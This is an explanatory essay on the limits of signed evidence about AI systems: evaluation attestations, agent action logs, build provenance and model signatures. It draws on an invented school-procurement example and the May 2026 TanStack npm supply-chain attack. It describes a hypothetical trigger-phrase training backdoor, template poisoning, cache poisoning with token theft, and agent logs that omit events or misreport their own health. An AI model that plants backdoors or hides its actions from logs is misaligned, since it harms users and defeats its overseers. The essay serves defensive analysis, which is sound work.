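# What signed evidence about AI systems certifies, and what readers infer from it

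## What a signed record is and how it is checked

A signed record about an AI system is a digitally signed statement about that system. Developers, auditors and software tools issue such records to document who built a model, which test it was given, what score it got, or what an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) did during a job. A computer can check the signature in a fraction of a second. A successful check shows that the record was signed with a particular cryptographic key and that nobody has altered it since.

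People who use these records usually want to know more than whether the signature is valid. A regulator wants to know whether the system is lawful, an insurer whether to cover it, and a school whether to buy it. In computer security, anyone who bases a decision on such a record is called a relying party. How much a valid signature justifies relying on the system depends partly on how signing works and partly on factors unrelated to signing.

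### Digests, keys and signatures

A digest is a short value that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common algorithm, digests are usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one sentence or the hundreds of gigabytes of numbers that make up a large language model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which approves such algorithms for federal use, calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest. A digest therefore identifies an exact version of a file, and changing even one number in a model changes its digest.

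Signing uses a pair of linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer shares. In most schemes, the signer's software computes the record's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. A reader's software computes the digest of the record it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If one character has changed, the digest is different and the test fails. According to the overview in NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

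Confirming who signed a record takes more than a mathematical check. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) distinguishes verification, the mathematical test, from validation, which adds assurance that the claimed signer owns the key. Without that assurance, in NIST's example, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim that it came from the President of the United States.

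### Certificates, dates and public logs

The usual remedy is a certificate, a small signed file in which a certification authority ties a public key to a name. The reader then depends on how carefully the authority checked the name. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, issues certificates to people who can log in to an account with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and its *Security model* treats a valid login as sufficient proof that the person owns the account. So the reader gets an email address or an account name, and has to find out elsewhere whether the account belongs to a competent testing firm.

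Certificates expire and keys leak, so the reader also needs to know when the signer signed. A timestamp authority can help by signing the record's digest together with the time. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes the result as evidence that the data existed before a particular time. The timestamp does not date any test that the record describes, since a firm could run a test in January and get a timestamp for the write-up in June.

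If a private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that readers should stop accepting it. Housley (2024), in *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates*, considers revocation pointless for short-lived login certificates, since they expire before the notice could spread. Revocation is useful for signatures on documents and code, because it gives later readers some idea of when someone discovered the compromise. Sigstore avoids much of the problem by creating a private key in memory, signing while a short-lived certificate is valid, and storing a timestamped entry to show that it signed in that period.

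Revocation applies to keys. If a testing firm finds a bug in its scoring script, its key is still secure, so the faulty record will still pass verification unless the relying party keeps a list of withdrawn records.

Sigstore stores its entries in a transparency log, a public list that accepts additions but no deletions. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares this log to a bulletin board where anyone can post and nobody can take a post down. The log is meant to let a company that watches it spot a signature in its name that it never made. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no outsider watches the log. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University runs a monitor that checks that the log remains append-only. The owner of an identity is responsible for watching for its misuse. Because anyone can post, an entry in the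 log does not show that anyone has reviewed its contents.

### An invented record, field by field

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a homework assistant to a school authority. Northgate, an invented testing firm, has tested the underlying model and signed a statement that the model with digest X gave toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts in dataset D. Northgate uses the format published by in-toto, an open-source project, for verifiable claims about how software is made. In this format, a signed envelope holds a statement, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the statement's fields.

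| Part | Content in the invented record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, on the envelope | Northgate's signature over everything below | Ties the record to a key |
| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 | Identifies the format |
| `subject`, name | "homework-model" | Optional label |
| `subject`, digest | SHA-256: X | Identifies the model file |
| `predicateType` | Address of Northgate's definition of a "toxicity test" | Identifies the kind of claim |
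| `predicate` | Dataset digest D; 10,000 prompts; 240 toxic replies; rate 2.4% | Holds the claim itself |

Only the digest connects the record to the model. Under in-toto, a name is optional, and the people who write and read the record decide what the name means. A record with the name of a famous model and the digest of some other file is still well formed.

The format places almost no limits on the predicate. The project offers a type for test results, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev lists its fields: the configuration, the overall result, a link, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. It has no dedicated field for a rate, so Northgate has written its own type. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a set of industry guidelines on protecting software from tampering, recommends this when no existing type fits. The meaning of "toxic" then depends on who or what Northgate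 used to judge the replies and where it set the threshold, so two firms could sign "2.4%" for the same model and mean quite different things.

in-toto's *Validation model* sets out the check step by step. The school authority supplies the model file, the signed record, a list of signers it recognises with their public keys, and the digest algorithms it accepts. The software tries each signature against each key on the list and rejects the record if none fits. It confirms that the contents are an in-toto statement of the expected version. Then it computes the digest of the model file, compares it with the digests in the subject, and rejects the record if none matches. After that it passes on the predicate type, the predicate, the matching subjects and the signers' names, and stops.

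That procedure does not test the contents of the predicate. If Northgate had typed 0.0%, or 240%, the check would have given the same result. The digest of dataset D is also in the predicate, so the software does not compare it with any dataset. The software never handles the prompts, the replies or the scoring script.

Next, a program called a policy engine applies the relying party's own rules. An example in Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* tests whether one field of a predicate holds the text "foo" and whether another matches a set time. The school authority could write a similar rule to refuse any model with a rate above 3%, but the rule would only compare the number in the record with 3%. Users can also check less than they realise. In the verifier source code on docs.rs, the expected signer and issuer are optional, and if a user leaves them blank, the software does not check for Northgate.

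Within those limits, verification rules out alteration after signing, so the vendor cannot change Northgate's 12.4% to 2.4% before the record reaches the school. It also ties the record to a key and, with a certificate, to an account or a firm. NIST adds that a reader can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which makes it hard for Northgate to disown a false figure later. But Sigstore's *Threat Model* says that a signature does not guarantee that the right person controlled the account, that the signer should have signed the message, or that the software is "good".

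### The roles in remote attestation

Northgate is an outsider to the system it tested, but many records about AI come from the software they describe. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes an agent whose software writes and signs a log of the agent's actions. If someone has secretly swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the log can have a valid signature and still misdescribe what ran.

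In remote attestation, a protected component of a machine measures what the machine has loaded, signs the measurement and sends it elsewhere to be judged. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. The verifier compares the evidence with expected values under an appraisal policy and issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own appraisal policy to that result and decides what to do.

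Birkholz and colleagues compare one version of this process to getting and using a passport. The citizen is the attester, the application and birth certificate are the evidence, the passport office is the verifier, the passport is the attestation result, and the immigration desk is the relying party. The immigration desk applies its own rules, so it can still turn away someone with a genuine passport.

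For the homework assistant, the attester would be the server that runs the model. Its evidence could include the digest of the model it has loaded, which the verifier could check against Northgate's digest X. The school authority would still have to decide which verifiers to believe, how old a result may be, and what it is willing to do with a machine in a known state. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about it. They describe a machine that passes as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

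### Two meanings of "attestation"

Bursell notes in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that people in computing use the word "attestation" loosely, and SLSA warns readers not to confuse attestations about software files with remote attestation. Both are cryptographic attestations, which are signed, machine-readable claims about a file, a build or a computation.

Accountants also use the word "attestation" for work in which they examine something that another party is responsible for, such as a cloud company's security controls, and give a written opinion on whether it meets stated criteria. A SOC 2 report is one example. The opinion rests on judgement and sampling and may involve no cryptography, whereas an automatic build script can produce a cryptographic attestation without any such examination. A vendor who advertises an "attested" model could mean either kind.

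Some related terms are also easy to confuse. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation or system against stated criteria, by someone with some independence from it. An evaluation, which is what Northgate carried out, is a measurement of how a system performs on chosen tasks. A certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets a published standard, often for a fixed period. The certificate that a certification body awards is unrelated to the kind that ties a key to a name.

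### From a valid signature to a decision

If the school authority checks Northgate's record, sees a green tick and buys the homework assistant, it has in effect made a six-step inference. Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold.

1. The record is unaltered. This fails if a salesperson changes 12.4% to 2.4% after signing, and the software catches it.
2. The signer is identified. The record is intact, but a thief who broke into Northgate's account signed it. The figure might still be right by luck; the school has lost its reason to believe it.
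3. The statement is true. Northgate did sign, but a technician loaded the wrong model file, and the real rate for digest X is 9%.
4. The system in use is the same one. The figure is correct for digest X, but the vendor has since switched to a newer model.
5. The result holds in use. The vendor still runs digest X, but dataset D consists of short, polite questions. Pupils hold long conversations full of slang, and toxic replies turn out to be three times as common.
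6. The result is relevant and sufficient for the decision. The rate in the classroom really is 2.4%, but at 50,000 prompts a day that means 1,200 toxic replies to children. The record also has no information on whether the homework help is correct.

The software settles step 1. It also settles step 2 if the school keeps a good list of keys and nobody has stolen one. It doesn't help with steps 3, 5 or 6. Step 4 depends on how the school gets the model. If the school has the model file, it can compute the file's digest and compare it with X, though the digest doesn't cover any instructions or filters that the vendor has added around the model. If the school uses the assistant as an online service, it has no file to compare.

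## Whether the signer's statement is true

Once the school authority's software accepts Northgate's record, the school knows that someone used a particular key to sign the figure of 2.4%. It still doesn't know whose key that was or whether the figure is right. Computer scientists worked out rules for this kind of reasoning around 1990, while designing networks whose computers had to verify one another's identity. The rules are useful for AI records because they require a reader to state each assumption separately.

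### From "K says S" to S

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) uses "principal" for anything that can make a statement, including a person, a machine or a key. If the signature on a statement S is valid under public key K, the reader can write "K says S", even if S is false.

A key "speaks for" its owner if the reader can treat any statement signed with the key as the owner's statement. A certificate is a statement, signed with the certification authority's key, that Northgate's key speaks for Northgate. The school can use the certificate only if it already lets the authority speak for Northgate about Northgate's keys.

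The school's reasoning then runs as follows.

1. K says that model X gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the prompts in dataset D. (The signature verifies.)
2. K speaks for Northgate. (The school accepts the certificate.)
3. Therefore Northgate says that the rate is 2.4%.
4. Northgate has authority over statements about toxicity rates. (The school assumes this.)
5. Therefore the rate is 2.4%.

The signature check supplies only line 1. The rules of Lampson and colleagues carry the school to line 3, but they don't establish that a statement is true, except in the case of handoff, where if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. A firm can appoint a signatory by saying so, but it can't lower a model's toxicity rate that way. This limit mattered little for access control, where a typical statement was a request such as "read this file" and the computer only had to decide whether the user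 had permission.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) has a rule for line 4. In its logic, a principal "controls" a statement if it is an authority on the matter and the reader should trust it on that matter. The paper's example is a server that generates encryption keys. Under the jurisdiction rule, a reader who believes that Northgate controls S, and that Northgate believes S, may also believe S.

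The logic contains no test of honesty, though the second condition looks like one. It defines "said" so that senders always believed their statements when they sent them, and the reader only has to check that the message is recent. Burrows and colleagues state that they describe only trustworthy parties. That was a fair simplification for login protocols, but a reader who applies the rule to a safety score has to assume both that the signer is honest and that it is competent to measure what it reports.

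*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) turns the idea of authority into rules a computer can apply to decide when engineers may act on work done by AI agents, for example by releasing new software. Each source of evidence has a profile listing the properties it can establish, and no source can write its own profile. The scheme rejects any evidence offered for a property outside its source's profile. A tool that runs software tests can't establish that a human approved the release, and a review by a language model can't establish that the reviewer was independent of the organisation. A profile for Northgate might include "toxicity rate on a named dataset" but exclude "safe for children".

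### One score, three signers

Suppose the school receives three copies of the same statement about model X, one signed by the developer, one by a paid auditor, and one by the machine that ran the test.

The developer knows the model better than anyone and can test it as often as it likes, so its competence is rarely in doubt. But the developer also sells the model, so a school that accepts the figure on its signature is trusting it not to distort a number that helps its sales, often with no means of checking. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 public claims by 12 model creators and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. The sample is small, and the claims that outsiders couldn't verify may well have been true.

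The developer has almost complete authority over a related statement, "model X is the file we released". Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* makes this point with an invented phone maker, PhoneCo, which alone can say authoritatively whether a digest belongs to a genuine release.

A paid auditor such as Northgate has less to gain from a low score, but the developer pays the fee, decides how much access to give, and chooses whom to hire next year. The school has to believe that Northgate would have reported 12.4% to a paying client. A field in the record marked "independent evaluator" wouldn't settle this, because the signer fills it in. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for signed records of what AI systems do, describes a tool that packages test results in this way, taking the evaluator's independence and level of access from a file where the user declares them.

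An honest auditor can also miss errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a checker who randomly samples 5 of the 40 claims in an AI-written document. If 2 of the 40 are false, the sample has about a 76% chance of missing both. An auditor who spot-checks 5 entries in a developer's test log of 40, where 2 are wrong, has the same chance of missing both and could sign a clean report in good faith.

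Using a machine as the signer largely removes the motive to flatter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a funding agency that uses a model to assess applications. The processor measures the model, the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the software it has loaded, and signs the result. The chip's manufacturer supplies the "speaks for" premise by certifying the key. An outside verifier then compares the measurement with a list of approved digests that the agency signed and published in advance.

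The processor can certify only what it loaded, and people chose the rubric and approved the list. If Northgate's scoring script recognises insults only in English, the machine will run it and sign a rate that leaves out every insult in Spanish. Sokolov's vocabulary for agent records has a similar limit. "Attested" means that the machine's state matches what its operator claimed, and a separate entry records whether anyone authorised the agent's action. An agent can therefore take an unauthorised action on an attested machine.

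### The claimant model

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project with contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and other firms. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a simpler procedure called the claimant model, in which the producer of an AI model signs claims about it. Consumers decide whether they trust the identity behind the claims, then check the signature. According to the guidance, if the signature is valid, "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation".

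In this procedure, the signature supplies the premise "K says S", and the certificate supplies "K speaks for A". The remaining premise, that A has authority over S, comes from the consumer's decision to trust A. The consumer makes that decision before looking at S, and it applies to anything A might sign.

That is a broad assumption, because CoSAI includes three kinds of claim. Integrity claims give a model's digest, provenance claims describe how the model was made, and property claims cover attributes such as test scores. A producer may be reliable about its models' digests but not about their test scores. CoSAI warns that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to add rigorous testing. But it also tells consumers that a signed score can assure them that a model performs above a threshold on a test dataset, which is true only if the producer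 is honest and ran the test properly.

If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI says the consumer can trust the claim's author less in future. That comes too late for the decision already made, and someone must first discover that the claim is false. The *Claimant Model*, which CoSAI is summarising, deals with discovery explicitly. It is part of the documentation for Trillian, Google's transparency-log software, and it includes a verifier, who can find out whether a claim is true, and an arbiter, who acts when it is false. In its example of a web certificate, a certification authority claims that it is authorised to certify a key for a domain, and a browser relies on that claim. Only the domain's owner knows whether it asked for the certificate, so the owner is the verifier. The browser's maker is the arbiter, and can remove a bad authority from the list that the browser accepts.

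CoSAI's summary leaves out both roles, although it links to the TrustFabric tutorial, which treats them as essential. In the tutorial, PhoneCo signs its software updates and lists them in a public log, then realises that a thief with its key could list a malicious update too. So it finds someone to check each part of its claim. Its own security team checks the digests and version numbers, and an outside company looks for malware. The tutorial also describes what happens after a bad result: PhoneCo replaces its keys, journalists publish the story, customers sue or a regulator imposes a fine.

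A verifier for Northgate's 2.4% is harder to find, because they would need the model, dataset D and the scoring script. If the vendor keeps the model secret, and Northgate keeps the dataset secret so that developers can't train on it, nobody outside the two firms can repeat the test. Trillian requires every claim to be falsifiable, and OpenSSF's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) gives "Vim is better than Emacs", a comparison of two text editors, as an example of a claim that is not. "Model X is safe" is not falsifiable either, unless the signer defines "safe". "2.4% on dataset D" is falsifiable, but only by someone who has the model, dataset and script.

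Trillian describes two strategies for someone relying on a claim. Under "trust but verify", they act at once and someone checks the claim later, which suits low stakes and a claimant with a good reputation. Under "verify before use", they wait for the check. "Trust but verify" works only if verifiers can find every claim that people rely on. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for making signed statements public so that verifiers can find them. CoSAI's consumer acts at once, without any arrangement for the later check. A school about to give an assistant to thousands of children has good reason to verify before use.

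*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes a broader criticism of cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying AI developers' claims. It argues that these methods rest on unexamined assumptions, that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and that people come to trust the process more than they should.

### What a signed log can leave out

A log of an AI agent's actions may contain thousands of statements, and readers also draw conclusions from what is missing. If the log records no file deletions, they assume the agent deleted no files. That conclusion is reliable only if the log is complete as well as true.

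Designers of signed agent logs acknowledge that a signature doesn't make a record true. Abak concedes that anyone who holds a valid key can sign a false report or leave events out. In AIREP, every record has a field for what it covers and another for what it doesn't, but the producer writes both. Each record also contains the digest of the one before, so the records form a chain. At the highest assurance level, an independent witness signs the latest link, which prevents the producer from removing records from the end undetected. This guarantee covers only the chain that the witness saw, and an event that the producer never logged leaves no gap in it.

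Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, report similar trouble with a product of their own company, Aurite AI. Every record in a batch can verify even when other records are missing. Each export must now state what period it covers and whether it is complete, and it must be marked incomplete if its completeness can't be confirmed. They got this wrong at first. They also admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again, although anyone with an earlier copy would have evidence of the change. One of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, because the system treated an absence of errors as a sign of health. A vendor has little reason to invent such failures, so these admissions deserve more weight than its claims about the product's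 strengths.

Omission can mislead even when every signer is honest. Suppose that in the invented example, Northgate tests the model ten times on dataset D with different instructions and different limits on the length of replies. The rates are 2.4, 3.1, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.7, 5.2 and 5.8%, an average of 4.1%. Northgate signs a correct record of each run and gives all ten to the vendor. The school's limit is 3%, so the vendor forwards only the 2.4% record. That record is true and its signer is competent and honest, but it gives the school a badly mistaken idea of how the model usually behaves.

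The vendor could get the same result by luck. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of scoring below the limit on any single run, ten independent runs give it a 65% chance of doing so at least once.

The same thing can happen within one document. Northgate might put all ten rates in a single report and sign the report's digest, and the vendor might show the school one page along with the digest and signature. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), which covers audit records for AI output, warns that such a partial view may still pass the signature check, even though the reader can't rebuild the signed record from it. The paper recommends that verification results state exactly which object the software checked. A Merkle tree, which is a more elaborate arrangement of digests, would let the vendor prove that the page belongs to the signed report, but the school still wouldn't learn what was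 on the other pages.

Northgate could reduce the problem by numbering each record, as in "run 1 of 10", and including the other nine rates in it. The school would have to trust Northgate about the total number of runs. But the vendor could no longer hide the bad runs by forwarding a single record, and Northgate could no longer help hide them without signing something false.

### What attribution makes possible

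A false statement is more useful signed than unsigned, because readers know who is responsible for it. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its current reports are unsigned and that anyone who handles them could edit them. The planned signatures would let an outside evaluator confirm that a result belongs to the exact version of the agent it names, which the proposal calls the minimum precondition for independent auditing.

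If someone repeats Northgate's test and gets 9%, Northgate can disown its figure only by saying that someone stole its key or hijacked the system that signs its records. It would then have to admit a security failure and revoke the key. The signature holds Northgate to its figure in this way only if the reader picked the right signer. In *AEX*, which describes a scheme for signing the replies of online models, Guan (2026) notes that if the signer is malicious, or the reader trusts the wrong one, the signature proves only that that party signed.

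How much a signer fears exposure depends on what it stands to lose and how likely it is to be caught. A signer with a throwaway account has almost nothing to lose. Suppose, however, that a flattering score is worth £50,000 to Northgate, and exposure would cost it £1 million in future business. On money alone, lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 5%. A signature makes that loss more likely once someone finds the error, but it does little to help anyone find it, which still depends on access to the model, the data and the script.

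Someone must also be able to impose the penalty. A browser maker can put a certification authority out of business by removing it from the browser's list of trusted authorities. Sigsum, a transparency-log project, describes a weaker arrangement for software publishers, in which there is no official arbiter and a publisher that makes a false claim loses only reputation. CoSAI's guidance leaves each consumer to withdraw trust separately, so a school that catches a false score protects other schools only if it tells them.

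CoSAI states that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails, but offers no legal argument for this. A signature can help a producer show that someone else altered its model after release. But if the producer signed a false score, the signature is evidence against the producer, including under any law that penalises false statements.

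## What build provenance and model signatures establish

Northgate's toxicity rate depends on people's choices of prompts, thresholds and scripts. Software developers also use a simpler signed record, in which a machine records how it made a file. These records are usually accurate, so they are a good test of how much a reader learns from a signed record that is true.

### What a build platform records

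A build turns source code into the package that users install. Many projects run builds on a shared service called a build platform, such as GitHub Actions. Build provenance is a record of one build. Under SLSA's guidelines, it identifies the finished package by its digest and describes who built it, how, and from which main inputs.

A project starts a build by giving the platform parameters, typically the location of a version of its source code. The platform's control plane, which is meant to be outside the project's control, fetches the first inputs and sets up an environment. The project's build steps then run in that environment and produce the package. These steps can run any code, including code written by strangers, so from Level 2 up, SLSA requires the control plane to write and sign the provenance.

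| Build Level | Requirement | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, signed or not | Mistakes, such as releasing code that is missing from the official repository | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build; impostor packages that claim another project's source | Someone interferes with the build itself |
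| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by other builds, insiders or holders of stolen passwords | The source code, a component or the producer is malicious |

SLSA matches its levels to past attacks. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the software. Provenance would have exposed that file, because the expected process had not built it. In the SolarWinds case, the attacker compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. SLSA says only that its higher levels make such an attack more difficult. It says that forging a record at Level 2 "may be easy" and that the level is partly meant to deter people who would risk a lawsuit or their job by doing so. Forgery at Level 3 should require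 a flaw that most attackers could not exploit.

Even at SLSA Level 3, the build steps may supply the digest of the finished package themselves. This adds little risk, since code that could report a false digest could also put something malicious in the package. But it means that the platform attests to the build process without having inspected the finished package. SLSA also doesn't cover the quality of the source code or the honesty of the producer, and it grades each package separately from its dependencies.

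### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack is an open-source project whose packages help programmers build websites. One of them has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The project publishes on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, through a release workflow (a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically). GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that proves which workflow is running. Both npm and Sigstore accept that token as identification, so the workflow has no stored password.

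The attacker combined three weaknesses. Another of TanStack's workflows automatically tested changes proposed by outsiders, and it ran their code with the privileges of TanStack's own repository. On the morning of 11 May the attacker proposed a change with hidden code that altered files in a cache of downloaded components, which GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. The release workflow used the same cache. At 19:15, nearly eight hours after the files were altered, a genuine update to the project started the release workflow, which loaded them. The attacker's code then ran inside a real release, where it could read the workflow's token from the machine's memory and use it to publish directly to npm.

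OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official security advisory, reports that the attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Installing one ran a program that searched the machine for passwords and keys, sent them to the attacker, and published infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. The program spread to about 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral AI. The software company Grafana Labs was hit the same day, according to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. The security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

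TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, who noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack admitted the attack could have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

### Accurate fields on a malicious package

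The malicious packages had valid provenance. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, reproduces the record for one of them.

| Field | Content | Why it was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | TanStack/router | The workflow belonged to that repository |
| Workflow | The release workflow, on the main branch | A genuine update to the main branch had started it |
| Builder | A GitHub-hosted machine | The code ran on GitHub's machine |
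| Run | Number 25691781302 | GitHub did carry out that run |

The record had no field for the cache's contents, the test results, or the step that published the package. In this run the tests failed, so GitHub skipped TanStack's normal publishing step, but the attacker's code sent the packages to npm directly.

SLSA's maintainers describe such records as what the build platform observed. That slightly overstates the platform's role here, because by their own account and Kurmi's, the attacker used the stolen token to get a Sigstore certificate and signed with it. The attacker had no reason to falsify the record, since the true repository and workflow made the packages look genuine.

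Steps 1 and 3 of the six-step inference held, since nobody had altered the record and its contents were true. Step 2 failed invisibly because an intruder was signing under the workflow's real identity. Step 6 also failed, because users needed to know whether TanStack had meant to release this code, and the record showed only where the build ran.

Stricter checks on the same fields would not have helped. Snyk advises projects to configure npm to accept packages only from a named workflow on a named branch. That is sensible against other attacks, but the malicious record contains the values Snyk recommends, the release workflow and the main branch.

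### The mistaken Level 3

Kurmi reported on the day of the attack that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Snyk also used the phrase "Build Level 3". SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, because the platform behind it does not guarantee isolation between builds.

The record that Kurmi reproduces does not contain a SLSA level. Under SLSA's scheme, someone has to assess the build platform and decide the highest level for which its signing keys should be trusted. A reader needs both that assessment and the record to determine the level. The builder's name isn't enough, because two projects built on GitHub can be at different levels. GitHub can support Level 3 if a project hands its build to a shared workflow written by someone else.

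The error could lead some readers to conclude that SLSA's highest level had failed, although nobody had tested it. Others, with a rule to accept only Level 3 packages, might let in any package with this kind of record. Both reports were right about the limits of provenance. Kurmi wrote that it confirms which pipeline produced a package, not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. An early guest post on SLSA's blog had similarly warned that a project can't simply generate an attestation and "magically be protected".

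### Would Level 3 have stopped it?

According to SLSA's maintainers, a platform that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack. Level 3 requires the platform to stop any build from planting false entries in another build's cache, accessing the platform's signing secrets, or influencing the environment of a later build. The attack did all three.

The argument is sound but nearly circular, since a platform that allows cache poisoning does not meet a standard that forbids it. There is encouraging evidence that a large platform can enforce the rule in practice. In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with others. It also changed a default so that workflows of the type the attacker first exploited now fetch outsiders' code only if the project allows it. The maintainers acknowledge that this weakness is outside SLSA's scope at every level.

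Level 3 would have blocked this route, but the same malware could have arrived by another. If the attacker had hidden it in a component that TanStack's build normally downloads, it could have copied itself into the package even in a properly isolated build, without access to the signing key. The platform would then have signed accurate Level 3 provenance for a malicious package. The maintainers concede that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still obtain provenance that passes verification.

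They suggest some further controls, with varying relevance to this case.

- Source records show whether a change to the code went through review. TanStack's source code was clean, so these records would have looked normal.
- An alarm could sound when a package appears from a failed run. Both of the runs that released malware had failed, so an alarm would have worked. But it would have depended on the attacker's mistake in breaking the tests.
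- Independent rebuilders compile the same source on their own machines. Where a build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give an identical file, a clean rebuild would not have matched the poisoned package.

Rebuilding is the most robust of these because it checks the product itself rather than the records about it. It is also practical for much ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, report that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used operating system, were reproducible in the project's tests.

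### What a model signature covers

AI developers have adopted the signing part of this system. With the model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which uses Sigstore, a publisher signs a list of digests of the files it releases, most importantly the weight files, which hold the numbers the model learned in training. According to *Sentry* (2025), the user can then check that nobody tampered with the files in transit. Under the claimant model, the publisher signs any claims about training or test scores separately.

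A model signature covers only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that format a user's message before the model receives it. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates or settings, so an attacker can change how the model behaves while the signature on the weights stays valid. This attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle, including templates and settings, and the user checks all of it when running the model.

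Many people also run a file that the original developer never signed. To fit a large model on an ordinary computer, they download a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Someone other than the developer usually makes this version, and its digest differs from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made it could sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest one could also produce a valid signature for a version with a backdoor.

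A user could instead repeat the quantization and compare digests, as Debian's rebuilders do. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized files on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, partly because the file format has no field for it. Only 19 stated which release of the quantization software the maker had used.

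Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files of a popular type from four of the collections, and reproduced none using only the published information. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight came out identical on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. So the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix with little effort.

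Still, a perfect match would show only that whoever quantized the original model had not tampered with it. If the original weights were malicious, the quantized model would be too, and the user's copy would still match it.

### Bills of materials and learned backdoors

An AI bill of materials is meant to show what went into a model. It extends the software bill of materials, which SLSA compares to the ingredient label on food. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a detailed set of records for a company to check before it lets a model into its systems. One group covers training:

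- the datasets, with their versions or digests and how the developer sampled from them
- the training scripts and their settings
- the software and hardware used
- the times of the run, a checksum of its logs and the digests of the files it produced

Another group covers the release and gives the model's name and digest, the file format, any code included with the weights, the results of malware scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. Tan and colleagues would put this group in a bill of materials in CycloneDX, an existing standard format, and sign the training records separately. They have not yet measured how well their proposed design works.

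Neither a bill of materials nor a signature reveals a backdoor learned in training, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger. Suppose someone slips 500 examples into the homework assistant's training data, and in each one the phrase "purple lighthouse" is followed by abuse. The developer doesn't notice, trains the model, and publishes a complete bill of materials. The digests of the dataset and the weights are both correct, because the developer computed them from the poisoned dataset and the weights trained on it. Northgate's figure of 2.4% is also correct if none of its 10,000 prompts contains the phrase.

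As with TanStack, every record is accurate and the product is malicious, but the model's backdoor would be much harder to find. The compromised TanStack package that Kurmi examined was 3.7 times the size of a clean version, with 23 extra files, and researchers could take the malware apart and read it. A poisoned model can have the same files and the same number of weights as a clean one, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading the weights. Scanners look for harmful code packaged with the weights. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors and that scanning files without running the model will not catch them all.

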